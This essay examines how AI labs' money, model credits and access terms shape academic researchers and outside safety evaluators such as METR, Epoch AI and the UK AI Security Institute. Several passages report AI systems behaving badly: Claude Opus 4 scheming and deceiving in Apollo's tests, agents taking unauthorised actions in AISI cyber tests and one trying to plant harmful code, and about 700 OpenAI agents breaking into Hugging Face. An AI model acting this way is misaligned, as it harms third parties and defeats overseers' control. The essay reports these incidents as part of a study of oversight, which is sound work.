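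OpenAI's newer university support gives it less control over research topics, but consists of access to its own product. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, from July 2026, offers 100,000 researchers free use of its models. It also counts NextGenAI towards a commitment of more than $250 million through 2027. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), OpenAI said its strategy was "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention". That describes the free subscriptions more accurately than the Michigan grants. In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the limit to 200,000 researchers and offered 50,000 new places to eligible applicants, first come, first served, which leaves OpenAI little chance to favour particular research questions.

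The OpenAI Foundation makes much larger grants. In September 2026 it gave $40 million, four-fifths of the NextGenAI total, to a single cancer centre at the University of North Carolina (ABC7 Chicago, *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research*, 2026). The same day, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in foundation grants to universities and nonprofits for scientific datasets. Cancer researchers rarely advise Congress on AI, so a small grant to a policy centre could affect AI rules more than these large ones.

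### What companies buy at Stanford

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) researches AI policy and takes money from technology companies. Its *Fundraising Policy* promises always to disclose corporate donations, including affiliate memberships, and to take gifts only from named donors known to the university. *Independence and Influence*, also by Stanford HAI, says that no outside entity determines the institute's research agenda, its results or their publication. Stanford HAI says its co-directors decide how to use unrestricted gifts.

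HAI has also published what companies get for their money, though these 2024 prices may have changed. A founding member commits to $5 million a year for three years. In return, Stanford HAI's *Founding Members Program* offers two places for visiting scholars and an $800,000 "wallet" that the company can use for research that fits its "priorities and corporate agendas". Stanford HAI's *Corporate Affiliate Program* costs $1 million a year and includes a $550,000 wallet. A founding member can therefore direct up to 16 percent of its fee this way, and an affiliate up to 55 percent. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, praises the "customizable, project-based collaborations" in Stanford HAI's *HAI Founding Members Program* (2025).

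This seems to conflict with the promise that nobody outside HAI sets its agenda. The way Stanford handles requests may partly resolve the conflict. At the university's AI lab, a member paying extra can ask to support a research area or a named professor, but the programme's director decides how to use the money, according to the lab's *AI Affiliates Program*. The lab also shares results from members' visits with every member and the public. If HAI handles its wallets similarly, a company can influence which subjects get more money but cannot pay for a particular conclusion or keep the results secret.

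Practice varies within Stanford. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, which is separate from the advocacy group with a similar name, charges supporters $50,000 a year. Its *Industry Affiliates Program* invites companies to help define research projects, but the centre publishes the research that members fund. The Stanford Daily reported in *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies* that the highest-paying members of some Stanford programmes can join governance boards.

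HAI's prices and rules are much easier to examine than NextGenAI's contracts. A reader can see that a company had a wallet and ask what the money paid for. But disclosure doesn't remove the company's influence over topics, and HAI's statement on independence would be more accurate if it mentioned the wallets.

### Why credits can bind more tightly than cash

A professor can spend OpenAI credits only on OpenAI's services, while she can spend cash on a student, a server or a rival company's model. If OpenAI ends the programme, she has to find money for the same services or redo part of her work with other tools. Michigan's computing money is closer to cash, since the university can choose the provider.

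A university group can gradually become dependent on a lab's support. Suppose it uses free credits from the lab to have a model classify 100,000 court judgments. It writes instructions that suit that model, checks a sample by hand and publishes the results. To extend the study a year later, it must either use the same model or repeat the checks on a new one. The lab controls the price and can retire the old model, which would prevent other researchers from reproducing the original result exactly. The group now has a practical reason to stay on good terms with the lab, even though it never had to sign away its independence.

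Whole universities can come to rely on a supplier too. Oxford first planned to give 3,000 academics and staff ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities. According to Oxford Law Blogs, all Oxford students and staff have had free access since the 2025/26 academic year, and the university's research policy recommends using it. Engadget's *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers* suggests that OpenAI could earn revenue later by making scientific fields dependent on its tools. This is an ordinary business strategy, and software companies have offered students cheap licences for decades.

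This dependence varies with the research. A biologist who uses a model to summarise papers can switch to another lab's model, or to one she can download and run herself, with some inconvenience. Someone who studies how ChatGPT responds to suicidal teenagers can't switch, because ChatGPT is the subject of the research. The researchers most exposed to pressure over access are therefore often the ones whose findings could embarrass the lab.

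### How many academics have industry ties?

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) was an early attempt to count these ties. It examined the websites and CVs of 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for links to 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. The narrow definition of a tie covered only grants or awards from one of the companies to the professor. The broad definition also counted company funding for the professor's graduate or postdoctoral training, and any past work for a company, including internships.

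Of the 149 professors whose funding was known, 77 (52 percent) had received a grant or award. Under the broad definition, 125 of 148 (84 percent) had a tie. These percentages exclude more than 100 professors with too little public information. The broad figure would fall to 47 percent of the whole sample if none of them had a tie, and rise to 91 percent if all of them did. The published 84 percent may be too high, because a single internship was enough to establish a tie, while ruling one out required a much fuller record.

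Abdalla and Abdalla were especially concerned about professors who had published on AI ethics. Of the 33 whose funding was known, 19 (58 percent) had received company money, the same share as among AI professors generally. The study does not show that the money altered anyone's conclusions, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that companies intended to influence academia.

The study is now mainly of historical interest because it covers four elite departments and ends before ChatGPT was released and Anthropic was founded. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2025 credited industry with nearly 90 percent of notable AI models released in 2024, up from 60 percent in 2023, though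 universities still produced more of the most-cited papers. These figures measure who does the research, so they don't capture professors who work only for a university but rely on a lab's grants or credits.

### University names in a lobbying campaign

A university can also lend its name to a company's cause by joining the same association. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 to promote open AI development, and its members include companies, universities and research groups. In 2025 the alliance campaigned against New York's RAISE Act, a bill to impose safety and transparency duties on developers of the most powerful models.

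On 10 June the AI Alliance (2025) wrote to the state's legislative leaders as representatives of an open source community that included "academic experts". It said its main objection was that the bill would make developers liable for later uses of their models that they could not control. This is a real problem for anyone who releases a model for others to download and modify, and many academics rely on such models. The AI Alliance also argued on its campaign page that the bill would discourage research and collaboration.

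The advertisements, titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth", began on 23 November, after the legislature had passed the bill but before the governor signed a weaker version. They cost roughly $17,000 to $25,000, according to Meta's public library of political advertisements, far less than the companies' lobbying budgets. The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* listed members including New York University, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Dartmouth, Notre Dame and the engineering schools at Yale and Penn.

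The Verge asked those universities about the campaign, and none had commented when it published, so it is unclear whether they knew about the advertisements beforehand or approved of them. Membership alone is weak evidence of support, particularly when an engineering school joins rather than the whole university. A dean could easily have signed up for shared research on open models without expecting to oppose a state bill.

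The alliance still benefited from having academic members when it claimed to speak for academic experts. It could have avoided the ambiguity by listing the members that endorsed the letter and the advertisements. Before joining such an association, universities could also ask whether it lobbies and whether they can opt out by name.

### The case for taking the money

Public funding is small compared with the cost of the most advanced AI systems. One of the US National Science Foundation's AI research institutes typically gets about $20 million over five years. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2024 estimated that the computing used to train OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 cost $78 million. An institute would have to spend its entire budget for almost 20 years to pay for that computing. Public support may also have become less reliable. Picciano pointed out in *OpenAI Announces ‘NextGenAI’ Higher-Ed Consortium*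 that OpenAI launched the consortium as the National Science Foundation was reportedly firing staff with AI expertise.

Most academics don't need to train a frontier model, and plenty of useful research costs little. But if universities refused all company support, more research on advanced systems would happen inside the labs, where the company chooses the questions and decides what to publish. Stanford HAI's *Corporate Programs* defends corporate membership partly by arguing that companies bring practical knowledge as well as money. When OpenAI funded The Alignment Project, it made the related argument that outside teams can pursue ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans. That argument is strongest when those teams choose their own projects.

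Some questions also need data that only a company has. OpenAI reports that roughly 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, sending about 8.4 million messages. An economist who wants to know whether this makes scientists more productive could survey them, but would learn much more by combining the survey with the scientists' ChatGPT usage records. OpenAI would have to provide those records while protecting users' privacy.

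Abdalla and Abdalla accept that critical research is nearly impossible without access to company systems. They propose changing the law to make companies give access to academics who have no ties to them. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines to share certain data with approved researchers. A similar rule for AI models would let researchers study a lab's product without first winning the lab's goodwill, though universities would still be short of computing power.

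## Model access and payment for safety research groups

Outside organisations that test a lab's AI models or review its safety practices are usually called third-party evaluators. Those that test models for dangerous behaviour depend on labs even more than most university researchers do, because much of what they want to study exists only inside a lab and the tests can use a great deal of computing. Evaluators need access from the lab. They also need money for staff and have to decide whether to take it from the lab.

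### What only a lab can provide

Evaluators want access to models before release, because a lab can fix a problem or delay a launch more easily than it can recall a model that millions of people are using. Labs also use new models in their own research before selling them, so some risks arise before release.

Outside groups can find it hard to test even a released model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. The model refused some test prompts, and the system passed others to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 percent, so a group that didn't notice would have published a score for the wrong model. Anthropic has good reasons to limit what the public can do with a powerful model, but testers who want to measure its capabilities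 without those limits have to ask Anthropic for a different version.

Outside researchers can't answer some questions without a lab's internal records. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers the dangers of AI systems that do AI research. Anthropic's argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including its tests of models' research ability and its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Without that material, METR could have judged whether the argument sounded plausible, but not whether the evidence supported it.

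Running the models also costs money. Labs charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 long tasks and runs each one ten times to get a reliable average. At $50 a run, testing the model would cost $50,000, and a group covering every major release would face the same bill many times a year.

The evaluator METR gets model access from the labs and funding from donors, while other evaluators charge the labs for testing. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures progress in AI, lists paid evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in *Funders*. It also built FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that OpenAI commissioned.

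| Arrangement | Who pays the group | What the lab gives | What the lab gets | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-funded assessment, such as METR's | Donors | Free model use and internal records | An outside assessment of its risks | METR, though the lab can hold back its confidential evidence |
| Paid testing, such as Epoch's model evaluations | The lab | A fee and model access | Test results | Depends on the contract |
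| Commissioned benchmark, such as FrontierMath | The lab | A fee | Test problems, with most of the solutions | Epoch publishes models' scores, but OpenAI owns the problems it commissioned |

### METR's donors and free tokens

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier labs or anyone giving at their direction. Its supporters include several foundations, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Audacious Project, which pools large gifts from philanthropists. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose any remaining ones in its reports on companies. *Featured Research* adds that METR takes no compensation for risk assessments, which cover both its reviews of labs' own safety reports and its tests of models.

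The rule on employees' donations used to be looser. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said in an earlier fundraising post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that the group was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. The change closes a gap, because lab employees often own shares in their employer, and a group that got 40 percent of its budget from them would have depended on the success of the companies it was assessing.

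METR has grown quickly without the labs' money. In August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its contributions in all of 2024 were $13.6 million. The two figures are not quite comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. But even spread over three years, the $71 million would be almost $24 million a year, well above the 2024 level.

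An evaluator can easily spend that much. Barnes explains that labs increasingly rely on details of how they trained their models to argue that the models are safe, so METR needs researchers who understand current training methods. The labs want to hire the same people and pay them very well. METR therefore has to compete with the labs' salaries even though it refuses their money, and it needs donors who will fund salaries that look high for a charity.

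The labs still give METR free use of their models. METR describes the number of tokens as significant and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes counted this among METR's conflicting incentives, and noted that several labs provided free access for research even when METR was not evaluating their models. METR could remove part of the conflict by paying the normal price for released models, although donors might not like their gifts going to the labs. It couldn't do this for unreleased models, which are not for sale.

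METR also has to keep the labs' information confidential. Its staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's outputs. METR tells staff not to comment on labs based on non-public information. They may point out, for example, that a lab's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but should avoid sweeping claims about which lab is ahead except in official communications. METR also warns staff against confirming that it does not have access to a model, since people could work out by elimination which models it does have access to.

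No lab would share much without confidentiality rules like these, but they prevent some of the best-informed outsiders from speaking freely about the labs. If a METR researcher saw something worrying in a confidential document, she couldn't tell a journalist or a congressional aide on her own initiative. The public would have to wait for a METR report, and the lab's agreement with METR might limit what evidence the report could include.

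### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work with labs included piloting evaluation procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, but that they had no formal arrangements committing them to provide access. METR ran the pilots under confidentiality agreements and had no right to disclose its findings, and its access was too limited for the pilots to count as audits.

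METR produced its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, under more formal terms. The report was a pilot assessment of the risk that companies could lose control of AI agents working inside them, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Under negotiated agreements, each company gave METR technical access to its models and non-public information about their abilities and the controls on them, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR. The access included the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, according to the summary in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

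METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company could then decide whether METR could publish non-public evidence, but it could not change or block METR's conclusions. If METR had learned that a company's monitoring system missed three in ten of the harmful actions in an internal test, it could have published its view that the monitoring was weak, but the company could have kept the figure out. Readers would then have had to trust METR's judgement, and the company could have dismissed the criticism as vague.

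A company could also withdraw from the exercise without METR announcing it. This is harder to defend than the rule on confidential evidence. A company that disliked its private report could have left, and the public report would have covered the remaining companies without indicating that one was missing. METR generally does not confirm who has given it access, which would have made a withdrawal even harder to detect. There is no evidence that any company did this.

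METR deserves credit for acknowledging that its need for good relations with the companies shaped the process. It had no legal power to make them take part, and stricter terms might have left it with two companies instead of four. If METR repeats the exercise, it could publish the list of invited companies before the work starts. Companies could still refuse or drop out, but people would know which ones had and could ask why.

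### Paid testing

Labs also pay outsiders to test their models. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offers payment to all its outside assessors, some of whom decline it, and that payment never depends on the results. An assessor that relies on repeat business still has the same worry about renewal as a small think tank with a grant. OpenAI also reviews what assessors plan to publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

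Apollo Research, a British group that tests whether models deceive people or hide their goals, has examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. In 2025 it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, which had schemed and deceived at high rates in its tests. Anthropic published that advice in its report on the model when it released a later version. The case shows that a lab can publish an outside tester's unfavourable findings, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of payment because the terms between Apollo and Anthropic are not public.

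Epoch AI is more open about how it does business. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants would, so that it doesn't subsidise its partners, and it puts any profit into its public research. This is a reasonable challenge to METR's approach, because when METR refuses payment, charitable donors cover the cost of assessments that are also useful to some of the world's richest companies. METR's donors presumably think its independence is worth paying for.

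Before accepting a project, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It also prioritises work with public results, with exceptions such as sensitive advice to governments. Epoch uses these criteria to choose projects, but its contracts do not necessarily guarantee them.

Most of Epoch's funding comes from grants and donations. Its largest listed donor, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has given almost $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch publishes the size of nearly all its large donations but not what OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI paid, and it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Readers therefore can't tell whether AI labs supply 2 percent of its budget or 20 percent. Epoch could show this by publishing the total it receives from AI companies each year, without revealing the price of any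 one contract.

Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, arguing that any gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. The stocks are part of a diversified portfolio, and one benchmark score is unlikely to change their value much. But they give Epoch a small financial interest in the success of the industry it measures, separate from its contracts.

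### FrontierMath

Epoch's openness about its customers follows a dispute over FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. More than 60 mathematicians helped to write the several hundred problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch kept nearly all of them unpublished so that models could not learn the answers from the internet. OpenAI paid for the work under a contract that initially barred Epoch from disclosing the funding. Epoch did not mention OpenAI when it announced FrontierMath in November 2024.

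On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved about 25 percent of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support at the same time, in a revised version of its paper. The disclosure attracted little attention until January, when someone complained on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that many contributors had not known who was paying. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six of the mathematicians had told her they had not known that OpenAI would have access to the problems and other labs would not. Most were unsure whether they would have contributed if they had known.

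The mathematicians had grounds to object even if OpenAI behaved properly, because some of them might not have wanted to help a lab improve its models, and nobody had given them an informed choice.

The arrangement also made OpenAI's score harder to trust, because OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them, but a lab can benefit from seeing a test without training on it. If its researchers noticed that many of the problems concerned number theory, for example, they could give the model extra practice in that field. They could also try several versions of a model on the problems and choose the one that did best. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI did either.

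Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about OpenAI's involvement. He said that future contributors would get clearer information about funding and data access at the outset. Epoch then published more of the terms, under which OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 as an independent check.

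In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored about 10 percent, far below the December result of 25 percent. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated, because the December result came from a different version of the model, probably using more computing power, and Epoch used a newer version of the problem set.

Epoch AI has since committed to disclosing any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry, and it names OpenAI as a partner in developing FrontierMath. It still works for OpenAI, which appears in the 2026 list for an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for the related project FrontierMath: Open Problems. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave $70,000 in March 2025 to improve the FrontierMath benchmark, and the foundation Schmidt Sciences supported a pilot of Open Problems later that year.

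These reforms deal with the secrecy, which was the contributors' main complaint, so mathematicians can now find out who is paying before they write problems. The reforms don't remove the advantage a lab gets from owning test questions its rivals can't see. To remove it, Epoch would have to withhold a larger share of the problems from every lab or find a donor to pay for the whole set.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute

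Money, good staff and an official role don't guarantee an evaluator access to a model. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK government, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but labs choose whether to give it access to new models.

Anthropic had given government researchers generous access to its models. In September 2025 it reported that they had received models at several stages of development, along with non-public versions and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Anthropic changed some of its defences in response to their findings. AISI published tests of the first Mythos model's hacking ability in April 2026 and later tested Mythos 5.

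Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. It uses the same underlying model as the generally available Claude Fable 5.1, but lets vetted users do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before the launch, although comparable American organisations had. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

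Anthropic's launch announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. It also said Anthropic was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. Mint reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the British institute lacked access, but if only American organisations had the model, Anthropic had not singled the institute out.

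That explanation is incomplete, as Ticong points out, because Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations and AISI could still test it. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them, which is a likely reason for the difference. A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, and a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report. It isn't clear whether the request came before the launch of Mythos 5.1, so the link is plausible but unconfirmed.

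The White House request and the absence of any other foreign users explain the decision better than retaliation against AISI does. According to Ticong, AISI had reported in August that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in its cybersecurity tests, and Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In one case an agent tried to slip harmful code into open-source software that outside developers maintain. A company might well prefer to avoid a tester who had just published that. But Anthropic acknowledged the episode and accepted that failures in its model's behaviour had contributed, and nobody has produced evidence of retaliation.

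De Zoete told the committee that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The Astra test could be consistent with the American policy if US officials had already tested the model. AISI could also test Mythos 5.1 later, if it gets access, but its findings would come too late to change the safeguards before launch.

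TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* collects several differing reactions to the decision. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that relies on labs to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law might not have helped here, though, because Britain could require testing before a company offers a model to British customers, and Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to any.

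## Embedded evaluators and who controls what they publish

An evaluator that tests a model from outside sees only what the lab sends it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work in their offices, with access close to an employee's and control over their own reports. Both have since signed agreements. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes fairly close to the promise, while OpenAI's are narrower.

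### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued for slower development of the most advanced models. His plan's first step was to bring in embedded evaluators, meaning third-party evaluators whose staff work inside a lab. Amodei wrote that they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported in October. Giving up that power to approve, change or block what an outside group publishes would be a large concession from a company with trade secrets.

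Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow Anthropic in expanding evaluators' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence" and control their findings, but should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. It also said that labs and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and that labs could still protect sensitive information. Those conditions leave a company a good deal of power. An assessor with complete control over its findings can still discover little if the agreed scope is narrow, and a company that decides what counts as sensitive can remove the evidence for a finding it dislikes.

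Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, according to the French technology site Clubic. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for the government, which decides whom to send and what they may see, whereas Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and no law requires it to keep them.

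Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in September, in a public letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. According to Reuters, the letter calls for:

- independent control of findings
- broad access to the labs
- protection from retaliation.

A lab can retaliate against an evaluator without breaking any contract, by declining to renew an agreement, answering questions more slowly or offering a narrower project next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

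On 14 October METR proposed terms of its own, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Timely publication matters because a lab that can delay a report for six months may not need to block it. By then the lab may have replaced the model, making the findings easy to dismiss as out of date.

### Reuters' account of the negotiations

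In their pledges, the companies said little about how evaluators would publish, and they took a stricter position in negotiations than in public. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had shifted by 8 October.

The companies worried that evaluators' staff could carry trade secrets to competitors. Proposals included having lab employees watch embedded teams as they worked and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at a second lab at the same time. The concern about leaks is reasonable, since there are few evaluators and several labs want them. But an evaluator who has worked in only one lab has nothing to compare it with, and an engineer may say less about a safety problem while a colleague is watching.

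Both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic said Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It had told evaluators it had worked with before that they would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. But for new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

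Reuters' sources were anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of what they said, because a right to approve reports is editorial control. OpenAI's reply is closer to a denial. But a company can control what a report reveals without approving the full text if it can remove whatever it considers confidential. Reuters also saw a contract between a lab and an evaluator that can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without consent. Technology companies commonly ask the firms they work with to accept such terms. The terms cause more difficulty in AI safety because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a new training method makes a model more likely to hide its mistakes, for example, both the public and the company's competitors have an interest in knowing about it.

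### The Hugging Face inquiry

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had already negotiated with OpenAI over this kind of information. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited the two groups to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher did the work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail.

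OpenAI defined the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the narrower 7 to 13 July, the week the investigators mostly studied. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and planned fixes. The investigators could therefore say a lot about what the agents did but could not say whether OpenAI had responded well.

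The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, starting on the evening of 29 July. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete, so they returned on 15 and 16 August. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit they received an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the agents' main message board. The final report drew on about 1,300 transcripts in all.

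If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, it would have relied on less than a quarter of that material. OpenAI deserves credit for extending it, and METR thanked the company. But the investigators got the fuller data only because they noticed the gaps and OpenAI chose to fill them.

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, it could redact any non-public information. The report's front page carries a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text says so. The text marks several such places:

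- The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chain of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others.
- OpenAI removed some figures about the transcripts, and even part of one agent's name.
- It also removed some context on how it had trained and used the internal model behind most of the activity.

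The last redaction probably matters most to other researchers. They can still learn what this model did, but they have less evidence about whether its training made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI may have had a good commercial reason to remove the passage, but nobody outside the company can weigh that reason against the passage's value.

The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, they wrote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but the investigators stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

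Few evaluators have documented their lab's influence so candidly. The disclosure deserves to be taken seriously because the investigators made it themselves, but the footnote doesn't identify which judgement calls changed or by how much. It is evidence that the need for future access affected how the report presented its findings, but not that OpenAI altered them. The report still included the damaging finding that about 700 agents joined an attack on another company.

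The investigators also depended on OpenAI's resources. They took no payment, in line with METR's funding rules, but used roughly $400,000 of free credits. They had far too much text to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model, and METR acknowledged that it could not rule out that the model had misled it. To avoid this, the investigators would have needed a capable open model to run on OpenAI's premises, or permission to send OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

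OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day, acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis. METR did not see the report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims, so METR's involvement is not an endorsement of the report.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

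Anthropic withholds some information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture, or technical design, of its models. It worries that evaluators who also work with other companies could leak the design. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after an internal review, when a safety question is important enough. Withholding these details may cause little trouble for someone checking whether Anthropic investigated an incident properly, but it could matter much more to someone studying whether a new kind of model will reason in a form that people can't read.

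METR can publish its views on the level of risk, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content.

Suppose METR concludes that Anthropic took too long to investigate a serious incident, and supports this with the date of the first warning, an account of the investigation and the amount of computing power the model was using. Anthropic treats computing power as a trade secret, so it could probably remove that figure. It could not remove the conclusion, and it could remove the dates only if they fit one of the agreed categories. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI could have removed all three pieces of evidence simply because they were not public.

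METR's right to complain gives Anthropic a reason to redact less, but a complaint wouldn't give readers the missing evidence. METR would also be complaining about a company whose cooperation it still needs, which is the worry it described in its Hugging Face report.

The terms are still much better than those of the early pilots described in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, or those of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), where each company could keep all its non-public evidence out of the report.

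METR accepted restrictions in return. Its embedded team has signed binding agreements and works separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. The separation makes it easier for METR to have people at several labs without passing on secrets, but a METR researcher who sees a weak safeguard at OpenAI can't ask the team at Anthropic whether theirs is better. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, so the six people at Anthropic make up more than a tenth of its staff. It would have to grow considerably to do the same at every lab.

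METR had publicly criticised Anthropic before getting this access. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated R&D was very low. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later, so evaluators evidently don't always lose their place after an unfavourable review. One case can't show how Anthropic would react to a much more damaging finding, such as evidence that it had hidden an incident.

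On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report. It isn't clear whether the embedded team wrote them. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports from outside for a year, so these reviews could equally be part of that work.

### SecureBio and Accenture

METR is the only evaluator with this much access to Anthropic. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and newer partners start in a lower tier while it checks that they are competent and can keep secrets.

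| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
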